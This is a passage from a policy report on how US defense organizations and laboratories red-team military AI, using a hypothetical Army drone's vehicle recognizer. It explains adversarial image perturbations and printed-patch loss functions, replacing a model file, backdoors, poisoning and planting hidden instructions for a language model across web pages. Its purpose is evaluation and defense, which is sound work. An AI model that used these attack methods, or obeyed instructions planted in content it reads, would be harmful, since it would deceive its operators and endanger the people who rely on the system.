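3. It replaces the file with an older, less accurate version of the model.
4. It waits to see whether the drones install the old version and whether anyone notices.

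If the drones accept only files with a valid digital signature, the team also has to steal the signing key or find an old signed version. None of this requires understanding how the model recognizes a tank.

A machine-learning team starts with the model and a set of photographs that it labels correctly. For each photograph $x$, with correct label $y$, the team looks for a change $d$ that makes the model $f$ as wrong as possible:

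$$\max_{\|d\|_\infty \le e} L\big(f(x+d),\,y\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The condition below "max" limits the change in each pixel to at most $e$, which keeps the altered picture close to the original.

Very small changes to an image can be enough to fool a model because their effects add up. Suppose a toy model multiplies each of 40,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "tank" if the total is above zero. A photograph of a tank scores 3. With $e$ set at 0.01, which a person would hardly see, the team moves every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each change subtracts only 0.0001, but together they subtract 4, so the score falls to −1 and the model no longer answers "tank". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically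 move the score by about 0.02, so a tester who only added camera noise would find nothing wrong.

Real models are more complicated, so the team works in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the loss. It then moves the pixels in the harmful direction and trims any change that exceeds $e$. This search can get stuck before it reaches the worst case, so a harmful $d$ may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

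Computing the gradient directly requires the model's parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that most commercial systems don't give outsiders access to them. A team that can only submit pictures could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, but a single step on the toy model would take about 40,000 queries, so practical query attacks use shortcuts.

To design a printed pattern, the team has to change the condition in the formula. It can't alter the sky behind the tank, so the new condition limits where the pattern may go instead of how much each pixel may change.

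| | Network team | Machine-learning team |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | Network addresses, staff names, perhaps a user account | The model file, or permission to query it many times |
| Looks for | A path to something valuable | Inputs that make the model fail |
| Main skills | Intrusion, stealth, writing attack software | Optimization, statistics, knowledge of the sensor |
| Evidence of success | A login that works, a file replaced | A failure rate over many images or flights |
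| Usual repair | A new password, a patch, a signature check | Retraining, a second sensor, limits on how people use the model |
| Retest | The same attack again | A new sample, with attacks designed for the retrained model |

These repairs are hard to schedule, but the certified teams' reporting system requires a network's owner to write a plan with dates for fixing each weakness. Researchers have studied altered images for more than a decade, yet Sinha and colleagues see little progress in making classifiers resist them. They recommend treating such attacks as a lasting class of weakness and building protection around the model. A realistic plan for the drone might therefore include a date for adding a second sensor but none for fixing the recognizer itself.

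### An open door and a failure rate

A network penetration team needs to succeed only once. If a stolen password opens the update server, the team has found a way in, and the owner can repeat the attack to confirm it. One successful attack on a model proves that the model can fail, but the Army also needs to know how often it fails.

If an attack works with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of seeing at least one success in $n$ tries is

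$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of working at least once in 100 tries, so more than a third of such tests would miss it. If the team flies 100 passes over a disguised tank and the drone finds it every time, the team still can't rule out a failure rate just under 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A drone with a true failure rate of 3% would find the tank on all 100 passes about 5% of the time.

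Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test must require 299 tries without a failure to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model that fails 1% of the time. By the same formula, testing for a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tries. At ten passes an hour, testing one kind of disguise would then take 3,000 hours of flying. Kaur concludes that no affordable test of this kind is enough when failures are sufficiently rare, and that the case for safety has to rest on other evidence.

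The arithmetic also assumes that the tries are independent, which flight tests seldom are. If the team flies ten passes on each of ten mornings and the result depends entirely on the morning's light, it has effectively made only ten tries. No failures would then be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

Whether a 1% success rate for an attack matters depends on whether the attacker or the defender can try repeatedly. A disguise that hides an enemy tank from a drone on 1% of passes is nearly worthless if the drone passes over 20 times. But an enemy can plant a hidden instruction for the headquarters' language model on 100 web pages at almost no cost. If the model reads them all and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63%.

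Two teams can therefore report very different figures for the same weakness. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how often published attack success rates hide differences in how teams count successes. One team might count single tries and report 1%, while another counts a target as beaten if any of 100 tries works and reports 63%. The teams also have to agree on what counts as success. For the drone, it might mean that the model draws no box around the tank, or that it draws one but labels the tank a truck.

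An attack's average success rate also doesn't show how its successes are spread across photographs. Suppose the average is 10% per try. If each try has a 10% chance of working on any photograph, 20 independent tries per photograph will succeed at least once on about 88% of them. If the attack always works on one photograph in ten and never on the rest, 20 tries will still succeed on only 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related pattern when they attacked a language model with 100 harmful requests. Raising the setting that controls the randomness of the model's answers barely changed the average success of a single try, except at the highest values, but it greatly changed how success was spread across the requests.

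Kaur's method also shows why the testers' skill matters so much. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a team breaks a weak model and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the model is weak change by the factor

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team has a 90% chance of breaking a weak model and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is weak to a ninth of what they were. Suppose instead that a network team with little training in machine learning would break a weak recognizer 5% of the time and an acceptable one 2% of the time. Its failure would multiply the odds by 0.97, which is almost no evidence. These figures are invented, since no such rates for certified teams appear to be public. A network team may well find a real path to the model file. The main danger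 in sending one alone is that it may also report that it couldn't fool the model, and the program manager may take that as reassurance.

An attack can also be too powerful to separate weak models from acceptable ones. If a team with full access can fool 90% of weak models and 85% of acceptable ones, its success is little evidence that a model is weak. Pixel-by-pixel attacks on undefended image models are probably close to this, which is another reason to test disguises that an enemy could build.

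### What certified teams lack, according to the Pentagon

DOT&E wrote in its March 2026 report that cyber test teams need more expertise in "AI and machine learning-based approaches to cyberspace attack and defense". Read literally, this means using AI to break into networks or defend them, which an operator could learn to do well without learning to fool an image classifier.

DOT&E separately wants people with expertise in data analytics and software integration who can collect enough data to quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It describes this as a need of the testing workforce in general, so it may expect the analysts who work alongside a red team to do the statistical calculations.

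DOT&E also refers to "counter-AI/ML Red Teams" and the tools they need, but doesn't explain whether these would be certified cyber teams with new skills or a different kind of team. In October 2024 its Cyber Assessment Program took part in an event at the Navy's surface warfare center in Crane. DOT&E describes the event as pairing attacking and defending AI capabilities, but the public account includes no results. DOT&E doesn't state in these passages that certified teams can't attack a model, though the published certification criteria don't mention the skill.

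### Ways to fill the gap

Retraining the existing operators is probably the quickest way to get modest results. They could learn to hide instructions in documents, check how a program protects its model files and try crude disguises. If Microsoft's experience carries over, these simple attacks would expose many weaknesses. The Army budget line in HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities* already includes money for such work.

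Optimization and statistics take much longer to learn. The teams are already short of experienced people, and operators can't attack weapon programs while they are in class. Those who return with both skills will also be more attractive to private employers. Staff cuts have left DOT&E itself with gaps in fields such as electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

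Sinha and colleagues favor mixed teams as the remedy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a similar recommendation in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, but they start from the opposite concern, that AI red teams focus too much on flaws in individual models and neglect the users and systems around them.

A team that combines network operators and machine-learning specialists looks like the best choice for a complete system like the drone, because each group makes the other more effective. If the operators steal the model file, the specialists no longer have to estimate its gradients through thousands of queries. The specialists can in turn give the operators a replacement model that passes the Army's accuracy checks, which an old version might fail. Microsoft's team also calls in outside experts when it can't judge an answer in a field such as medicine. The equivalent for the drone might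 be an experienced tank crew, who know which disguises would survive a day of driving.

Teams that mix network and machine-learning specialists are harder to organize, because both groups need clearances and have to be free in the same weeks, and the rules of engagement have to cover the model as well as the network. The evidence for mixed teams is also mostly argument and experience. No study seems to have given a network team, a machine-learning team and a mixed team the same system and counted the weaknesses each found.

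Separate AI teams make more sense early in development, when the drone's maker has a model but no ground station to break into. They can work on a closed range without certification and study one kind of model in more depth. Later, each team may leave the software between the model and the rest of the system for the other to test. For example, a small program on the drone shrinks every camera image before the model receives it. The network team may consider this program part of the AI, while the AI team considers it ordinary software. Neither would then test it, and an enemy could exploit a weakness they missed.

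Automated tools let any of these teams run thousands of tries and estimate how often a failure occurs, which hand testing rarely does. Microsoft's free tool, PyRIT, generates variations of a prompt, runs known attack strategies and scores the answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automatic scoring worked for simple judgments, such as spotting hate speech, and was less reliable in specialized fields. According to Sinha and colleagues, most open-source tools for attacking AI are still research code that nobody regularly maintains, and they leave much of the software around the model untested.

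Tools also can't choose what kind of failure a team should look for. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, makes this point about software that automates prompts. At GRT 2, a public red-teaming event, judges spent a whole weekend evaluating the submitted reports by hand.

For the vehicle recognizer, software could try thousands of patterns on stored photographs overnight and narrow them to three worth printing. The field test would be no shorter, because the Army would still have to fly 299 independent passes over a real tank to rule out a 1% failure rate for even one of those patterns by Kaur's standard.

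## Which defense offices have built teams to attack AI itself?

As of late 2026, no defense office appears to offer a standing team that attacks AI models the way certified red teams attack networks. The most serious attempt to build one is SABER, a two-year research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Other offices supply tools, advice or occasional exercises.

### SABER's plan for a mixed team

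Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the SABER program, presented the plan for it to potential contractors in March 2025. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) wrote that operational AI red-teaming, which means attacking a complete system in the conditions where troops would use it, "does not exist". The Pentagon also had no test site for such attacks, no adequate tools, and no organization with proper guidelines for certifying an AI red team. Bastian had a reason to stress the gap because he was making the case for a new program, but DOT&E was still developing its own methods that year, which supports his main point.

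SABER's red team combines physical objects, mathematical attacks on the model, network intrusion and electronic warfare. Companies develop the techniques, and a government team uses them. That team includes military operators and research laboratories. Bastian lists eight places to attack, from the scenery a vehicle films for training data to the live feed into the finished model. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the targets are ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years.

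The first series of experiments uses a self-driving ground vehicle. Its developers try to raise its average speed over rough terrain, while the red team tries to slow it down by confusing its perception. The second series uses a drone on reconnaissance and strike missions, and the red team tries to make those missions fail. Each series lasts nine months and includes four experiments of at least a week.

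DARPA's team may break into a computer or jam a signal, but only to make the AI fail. The agency's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives the example of hacking a sensor to corrupt its images. Cutting off a vehicle's radio wouldn't count, so a system SABER had tested would still need an ordinary cyber test.

DARPA excludes language models from SABER. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian explains that industry already red-teams them but neglects older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. SABER would suit the Army drone's vehicle recognizer but would exclude the headquarters' language model.

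The experiments also vary how much the attackers know, from full access to the model to "hidden-box" access, which apparently means they can't even query it. If DARPA reports the results separately for each level of access, they could show how much an enemy gains by recovering the model file from a crashed drone. Poisoning may be harder to study. DARPA plans to test poisoned data, which has an effect only if a model is trained on it, but doesn't guarantee that the developers will retrain their models.

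### How SABER keeps score

Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle that slows from 20 to 10 kilometers an hour has a $P$ of 0.5. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, on normalized scales, and the three weights $\theta$ add up to one. $R$ rises when the team does more damage, works faster or spends less. DARPA hopes $R$ will be 40% above its baseline by the fourth experiment in each series.

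The team could reach that goal without doing any more damage. Suppose $P$, $T$ and $C$ all start at 0.5 with equal weights, so $R$ is 2. If the team cuts $T$ and $C$ to about 0.286 each, $R$ rises to 2.8, although the vehicle is no slower under attack than before. A cheaper attack matters because more enemies could afford it, but the Army would need to see the three numbers separately.

For the drone's score, Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. That would make $R$ fall as the attacks got better, so DARPA presumably means the success rate.

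The baseline is also a weak comparison. SABER's hypothesis is that a team with the new techniques and tools will assess these systems better than a team without them. But the baseline comes from the program's own first experiment in each series, and DARPA expects little or nothing from the contractors at the very first experiment. Later gains could come from better tools or from familiarity with the vehicle. To tell which, DARPA would need a second team with equal practice but only ordinary tools.

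### SABER's money, schedule and secrecy

DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million for SABER on February 1, 2026, according to SAM Daily's copy of the official notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

The program begins with four months of planning, followed by nine months on the ground vehicle, nine on the drone and a short wrap-up. If the program started between February and May 2026, the ground-vehicle experiments should be under way in December 2026, and the drone experiments should begin between March and June 2027. No results appear to be public.

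Outsiders may never see many of SABER's findings, because the program is Secret and its contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. Fixing the systems is outside the program's scope, but the red team will tell the developers what it finds.

DARPA wants the toolkit to stay in use after the program ends. Bastian's long-term aim is an AI agent that examines information about a system and recommends which attacks to try, but someone would still have to employ the people who carry them out. SIGNAL Media lists DOT&E, Cyber Command, the NSA and offices in the Army's simulation and training organization among the partners. The Army organization seems a natural place to continue the work because it is the parent of the Threat Systems Management Office, whose certified red team already tests weapon programs. However, being a partner doesn't oblige an office to fund or staff a team.

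### The CDAO's tools and exercises

SABER's predecessor at DARPA, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), focused mainly on defenses, but its researchers needed attacks to test them. ExecutiveGov (2021) describes two of GARD's public products: Armory, software for testing models against attacks, and a collection of images of printed adversarial patches in real scenes. Armory uses attacks from the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Researchers from IBM, Google and the University of Chicago took part in GARD.

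*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), later listed both Armory and the toolbox as testing tools. CDAO also has a collection of compatible test software called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. One tool in the collection, HEART, combines part of the toolbox with guides and an interface for people who write little code. The drone's testers could use HEART to run standard attacks on the vehicle recognizer without waiting for a red team. They would still have to judge whether an enemy could carry out the same attacks in the field.

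The CDAO has also organized red-team exercises for language models, including one with cash bounties in spring 2024. For a later pilot, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 200 people, including clinicians and health analysts, to test how well three language models could summarize clinical notes and act as medical advisers.

The pilot produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. That is about four per person, but the count doesn't measure how serious they were. Clinicians are well placed to notice a dangerous summary, though most presumably had no training in attacking software. A CDAO spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the program was one way to bring different kinds of expertise into AI testing.

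It is unclear who would run the next exercise because the office has changed so much. An organization chart shows a deputy for acquisition and assurance in February 2025 (CDAO, 2025). The office later decided to eliminate its chief technology officer's directorate as an efficiency measure, according to MeriTalk. In August 2025, the deputy secretary of defense moved the whole office under the research and engineering chief (CDAO, 2025).

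In May 2026, CDAO's *AI Assurance* web page had only "Coming Soon" under its heading. The description of the office's mission and projects on CDAO's *Organization* page is mostly about getting AI into use quickly and names no test or red-team unit. The testers may have moved to other parts of the office, but a program manager couldn't find them from these pages.

The government is still looking for automated tools to test AI models. In March, DefenseScoop (2026) reported on a solicitation for a system that would run hostile prompts and simulate a degraded network, among other tests.

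### The NSA's center

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023. An NSA study had identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major challenge, according to SecurityWeek. By November 2026 the agency had renamed the center the Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA claims decades of expertise in "super intelligence", so it seems to use the term for AI in general, and the center probably hasn't turned to hypothetical future systems.

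In *Super Intelligence Security Center*, NSA gives the center three tasks: detecting and countering vulnerabilities, working with industry and outside experts, and promoting good security practices. The center's public output includes joint guidance on AI data security, which NSA announced in May 2025.

The NSA promises "a hacker mindset" but mentions no red team, staff numbers or budget. The center may do red-teaming that is classified. The NSA also evaluates every certified cyber red team, so it would be an obvious choice to evaluate AI red teams if the Pentagon decided to certify them.

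### The Crane event and the 72 assessments

DOT&E has concentrated on methods for other organizations' teams. The October 2024 event at the Navy's Crane center brought together the military services, universities and government-sponsored laboratories. DOT&E said they paired "red and blue AI/ML-enabled capabilities", which suggests that the attackers' tools themselves used AI. The event may therefore have been as much about AI-assisted hacking as about ways to fool AI such as the drone's vehicle recognizer.

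The CDAO and contractors took part in DOT&E's three working groups on methods and tools for assessing and attacking AI. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E also completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing the survivability of AI systems. That report may describe DOT&E's methods in more detail.

The Cyber Assessment Program's table labels only one of its 72 events "AI/ML", which probably undercounts the program's work on AI. The table sorts events by type and doesn't show which systems contained AI. If a red team attacked a headquarters that used AI to rank targets, DOT&E could list the event simply as an exercise. Five other events are described only as "Other". The table also leaves out tests that weapon programs arranged outside the Cyber Assessment Program.

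DOT&E doesn't identify the one labeled event, so it could be the event at Crane rather than an attack on an AI system in service.

The CDAO, Indo-Pacific Command and DARPA all wanted the program's help assessing AI in fiscal 2026. DOT&E may struggle to provide that help after its staff cuts, since GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff already had more work than they could handle.

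### Efforts in the services

In SIGNAL Media's coverage of the Army Cyber Institute, a research center at West Point, Bastian argued that the Army needs new red-team capabilities for AI systems in general, citing Linchpin, the Army's program for developing and supplying AI models, among other examples. Bastian was describing a need, and the Army's budget line for AI test tools isn't evidence that it has people who can use them.

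The Navy's clearest public contribution is the event at Crane. The Navy, the Air Force or another service could have a small or classified AI red team that doesn't appear in public records.

### What Congress has ordered

The fiscal 2026 defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025, makes the Secretary responsible for securing the Pentagon's AI. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) summarizes section 1512 as requiring the Secretary to develop standards for testing and auditing AI and to issue a department-wide policy on threats such as model tampering, prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Checking many of these protections will require attacking the models, but the summary doesn't name an office responsible for doing so.

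According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy was due within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026, and a report to Congress was due by August 31. The report had to identify gaps and recommend any new authority or resources, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. That made it a natural place for the department to ask for a standing AI red team.

Section 1513 covers AI that the Pentagon buys. It requires the Secretary to develop a security framework and weigh the cost of each requirement against its benefit, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The advocacy group ARI, which lobbied for the section, expects it to encourage vendors to guard against model theft and poisoned training data. If the drone's contract required such protection, the Army would need someone who could try to poison the data.

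Section 1533 creates a team drawn from several offices to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. Its members could require red-team tests without being able to run them.

A House Armed Services Committee draft for fiscal 2027 included a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. This could give AI red teams an established place to send their findings, which network teams already have. A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would put the CDAO in charge of moving AI into operational use and preparing for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can. Both were proposals, and the final act may differ.

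### What a program manager can use

The table shows what the manager of the Army's drone could expect from each organization in late 2026.

| Organization | Kind of effort | What the manager could get |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's SABER | Temporary research program | Perhaps the toolkit, after the program ends in 2028 |
| NSA's center | Standing office | Published guidance; any red-team service isn't public |
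| CDAO | Standing office | Test software, and perhaps another exercise for language models |
| DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program | Standing program, mainly for military commands | Possibly a special assessment, but no routine service for every program |
| Threat Systems Management Office | Standing certified red team | A cyber attack on the drone; its skill with AI models isn't public |

Only the last of these is clearly a team the manager can book. The manager would probably have to find any machine-learning specialists at a laboratory or company, and judge their skill without a Pentagon certificate to go by.

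## What do government-sponsored research laboratories test?

A program manager who can't get machine-learning specialists from a Pentagon office could ask a government-sponsored laboratory that employs them. The main candidates are the MITRE Corporation, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). Their public work on attacking AI consists mostly of catalogs, free tools and experiments on widely available models. If they have attacked the model inside a particular weapon, the results are presumably classified.

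### MITRE's catalog, tool and photographs

MITRE is a nonprofit company that runs several FFRDCs, including the National Security Engineering Center, whose main sponsor is the Pentagon's research and engineering office. It has an AI Red Teaming Lab, but outsiders are more likely to know ATLAS, its public catalog of attacks on AI. MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of methods hackers use against ordinary networks, and means the two to complement each other. A team planning an attack on the Army's drone could look up ways to steal a maintainer's password in ATT&CK and ways to poison the training photographs in ATLAS. In November 2023, MITRE and Microsoft added more attacks on generative AI to ATLAS, including attacks on language models like the one at the targeting headquarters (MITRE, 2023).

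ATLAS works best as a checklist. A red team using it might remember to look at the firm that supplied the drone's base model, but someone still has to build a backdoor in that model and test whether it survives the Army's retraining.

MITRE and Microsoft also built a tool called Arsenal, which MITRE (2023) announced in March of that year. It combines ATLAS with Counterfit, Microsoft's library of automated attacks on models, and CALDERA, MITRE's software for simulating network intrusions. It is meant for security specialists without a deep background in machine learning, a group that includes most operators on certified cyber red teams. MITRE described Arsenal as its first major open-source tool set for red-teaming AI.

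Tools like Arsenal make attacks easier to run, but a failed attack is still hard to interpret. If an operator can't fool the vehicle recognizer, the model may be robust, or the operator may have chosen the wrong settings. It takes a specialist to tell which, even though the tool was supposed to remove the need for one.

MITRE's clearest published experiment dates from about 2020. Its researchers printed patches designed to fool object detectors, put them in real scenes and took more than 1,000 photographs. They tested the patches on detectors whose parameters the patch designer had used and on detectors the designer had not seen. They also trained a separate model to spot patches, using images with digitally added patches. This model had high precision, but the researchers doubted that this kind of defense would work against new types of attack. If the Army trained such a model on known patterns,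 an enemy could respond by designing a different one.

The collection was part of MITRE's best-documented work for a defense program. MeriTalk lists the company among the members of DARPA's GARD program.

### The SEI's response team

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The institute is the only FFRDC that focuses specifically on software security and engineering, according to the university's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*. It created the first computer emergency response team, a group that helps organizations deal with attacks on their networks.

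In November 2023 the SEI applied the same idea to AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes a group that analyzes and responds to threats and incidents involving AI and leads research on fixing the weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that two of the group's leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, presented their early experience at a security conference in 2024.

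Unlike a red team, which starts with a target, a response team starts with a suspected attack. Suppose soldiers noticed that their drones kept missing trucks under one kind of striped tarpaulin. A response team could find out whether the stripes were an attack or a coincidence. If the weakness came from the base model, the team could warn every other program that had bought it. The Army's own red team would have no reason to know which programs those were.

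Such reports could also help red teams imitate real enemies, because there is little public evidence of foreign militaries attacking American models. But soldiers would first have to recognize a wrong label as a possible attack and know where to report it. Many would probably assume the drone had simply made a mistake.

The SEI's defense contract also paid for Sinha and colleagues' comparison of 168 red-teaming papers. It supports the SEI staff's view that network and AI specialists should work together. It doesn't show how often SEI staff can break a model, which a program manager would want to know before hiring them.

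### Lincoln Laboratory's smaller public record

MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, another FFRDC under the same Pentagon office. Its public record on attacking AI is the thinnest of the four, perhaps only because more of its work is secret. Nine of its staff members contributed to *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Kratkiewicz, Staheli and colleagues), which advised the standards institute on making AI more robust and trustworthy. The laboratory has also released the Responsible AI Toolbox, free software that developers can use to compute small harmful changes to a model's inputs and train the model to resist them.

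David Martinez, a senior manager at Lincoln, took part in a National Academies workshop panel on adversarial attacks. The moderator, Lee, argued that practical constraints, such as image compression, may limit what an attacker can do. Compression that throws away fine detail could erase the pixel changes described earlier, because a change of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 is only about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The attacker can try to design a change that survives compression, but must first learn that the drone compresses its images and how.

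A laboratory that works with military sensors is well placed to know details such as how a drone compresses its sensor data. A university team attacking the drone's AI model might skip the compression and report a weakness that doesn't exist on the real drone.

### Backdoors and viewing angles at APL

APL is a UARC of Johns Hopkins University, and its main sponsor is the Navy. APL's Intelligent Systems Center studies attacks on AI. According to APL's *Robust and Resilient AI*, the center develops ways to detect and remove Trojans (backdoors) and to measure how well models withstand attacks and natural changes in conditions. It also evaluates new AI technologies in what APL calls its "trusted technical adviser role".

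The center's published attacks are mostly a few years old. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) describes how an APL team put a backdoor into a common object detector. It also describes a method for evaluating printed patches and the factors that affect their success.

One of those factors is the viewing angle. A patch on a tank's roof looks like a rectangle from directly above and a thin sliver from near the horizon. In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) tested how patches perform as they move and turn relative to the camera. They proposed a score that averages a patch's success over many such changes, and found that a patch stops working once it tilts too far from the camera.

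An average across viewing angles can mislead, although it is fairer than a single figure from the attacker's best angle. Suppose one patch hides a tank on 90% of passes from directly overhead, 60% at 30 degrees off vertical and none at 60 degrees. A second patch hides a tank on half of passes at every angle, so both average 50%. A drone circling its target would quickly find the first tank from the side, while the second might stay hidden longer. The Army would need the results for each angle to know which patch was more dangerous and how the drone should fly.

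APL has also worked on TrojAI, a US intelligence program for detecting backdoors. Mike Wolmetz, who managed APL's research on human and machine intelligence, said in 2020 that the problem favored attackers: "easy to insert vulnerabilities, often impossible to detect". A laboratory can test a detection tool by building many models, hiding backdoors in some of them and counting how many the tool finds.

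A tool that does well in such a test may still be of little use to a buyer. It might catch 90% of the models with backdoors and wrongly flag 5% of the clean ones. If one in 1,000 models that the Pentagon buys has a backdoor, that tool will raise about 55 false alarms for every backdoored model it catches. Someone would have to examine every flagged model by other means.

In April 2026 Johns Hopkins APL announced that it could build a large language model from scratch. This ability is meant partly for vetting the models the government uses and evaluating those its adversaries deploy. It should especially help researchers study backdoors, because a team that controls every stage of training can plant one at a known point and see whether later stages remove it. But a laboratory's own model is likely to be much smaller than the best commercial ones, and the results may not apply to those models.

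### A recent test of printed patches

The MITRE and APL patch experiments don't show how well such attacks work from the air today. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes a newer experiment from Incheon National University in South Korea. The researchers attacked YOLOv3, an older but popular detector that they had trained to find cars from above. They knew the model's parameters, so their results are closer to a best case for the attacker than to what an enemy could normally expect.

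For each training image $i$, they adjusted the patch $P$ to reduce

$$L_i(P)=\max(\hat S_i)+\delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P)+\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

The first term is the detector's highest objectness score, which measures its confidence that a box contains an object. The second penalizes colors that a printer can't reproduce. The third penalizes sharp differences between neighboring pixels, which makes the pattern smoother. $\delta$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 2.5.

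Woo and Lee tested a sheet of about 119 by 84 centimeters on the car's roof, and strips 3.2 meters long and 20 centimeters wide on the ground around the car. In digital images, the strips worked better and cut the objectness score by as much as 86%. With real cars and printed patches, the roof sheet worked better because it was consistently visible, and it reduced the score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. A car that normally scored 0.9 would then score about 0.18 to 0.31, so a detector set to ignore anything below 0.5 would miss it.

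Because of this reversal, a red team that uses stored photographs to decide which disguises to field-test could choose the wrong ones. In this experiment, it would have printed the strips and left out the more effective roof sheet. Simulating fog and changes of light during the design stage didn't reliably help either, and sometimes made the patches worse.

Other evidence suggests that these attacks are harder than they look. In an earlier study, researchers put printed patches in desert scenes to test them against detectors trained on aerial and satellite images. They had far more difficulty than previous experiments had suggested, and concluded that the real-world danger may be overstated. DARPA says it started SABER because researchers usually test attacks under much cleaner conditions than a battlefield, and nobody had practically demonstrated them in operational settings. A government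 laboratory could contribute most by repeating the Korean experiment with the Army's own detector, at the drone's actual height and speed.

### Attacks made by hand

Laboratories beyond these four also attack AI. One is the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Lantern*. The paper objects to the way academic researchers usually measure attacks, which is to run one attack on thousands of images and report the share that succeed. A real attacker who wants to get past one camera would adjust the attack to one image until it worked and looked innocent.

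Their tool, Lantern, makes attacks of this kind. The user chooses a model, an image and an attack from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, draws a mask over the part of the image that the attack may change, and looks at the result. In one example, they report making a model classify a minivan as a sports car by changing only the area around the bumper. In another, they attacked a face recognition model. Changes above a certain size made the picture suspiciously noisy, so they adjusted other settings until the changes were hard to notice.

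These are demonstrations on single images, so they don't show how much better a hand-tuned attack is on average. But Young and colleagues are probably right about how an enemy would behave. Even if the standard attack hides only 5% of tanks, an enemy who spends a week on one important tank may have a better chance of hiding it. A good test of the drone would report both the standard attack's success rate and how long a skilled person needed to hide a particular tank.

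### What laboratories add, and where they fall short

These laboratories have the researchers that certified cyber red teams mostly lack. They also have the computers a red team needs to train models when it builds a backdoor or a substitute for a stolen model. Their staff can get clearances and work with classified data.

Continuity of staff may be just as valuable. Troops on a service's red team move to new posts, and experienced civilians leave for private companies, but a laboratory with a five-year contract can keep the same people on a problem for longer. If the Army retrained the drone's model every three months, a laboratory team could save the attacks that broke the third version and try them on the ninth, while a new team would have to rediscover them.

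The laboratories have no authority of their own to attack live defense networks, so their specialists would have to work on a closed range or alongside a certified team.

The laboratories' AI attack groups also appear to be small, though none of the four seems to publish their size. MITRE had about 9,400 employees in 2025, according to the local news site FFXnow, but most work on other things, such as air traffic and health care.

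The laboratories also lack a regular place in the purchasing process. In slides for SABER's potential contractors, DARPA (2025) states that cyber testing has six phases, from understanding the requirements to an adversarial assessment of the finished system, and that no such phases exist for AI security. A program manager therefore has to think of asking a laboratory, find the money and make room in the schedule.

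Finding the right laboratory is another problem. A Pentagon review in 2026 identified almost 90 entities in the defense research system, according to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*. The review recommended a searchable database of specialized infrastructure and test facilities, which would help a manager find a desert range or a cold chamber. The database would also need to cover skills to help the manager find people who can attack an image classifier.

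### Layoffs at MITRE and the SEI

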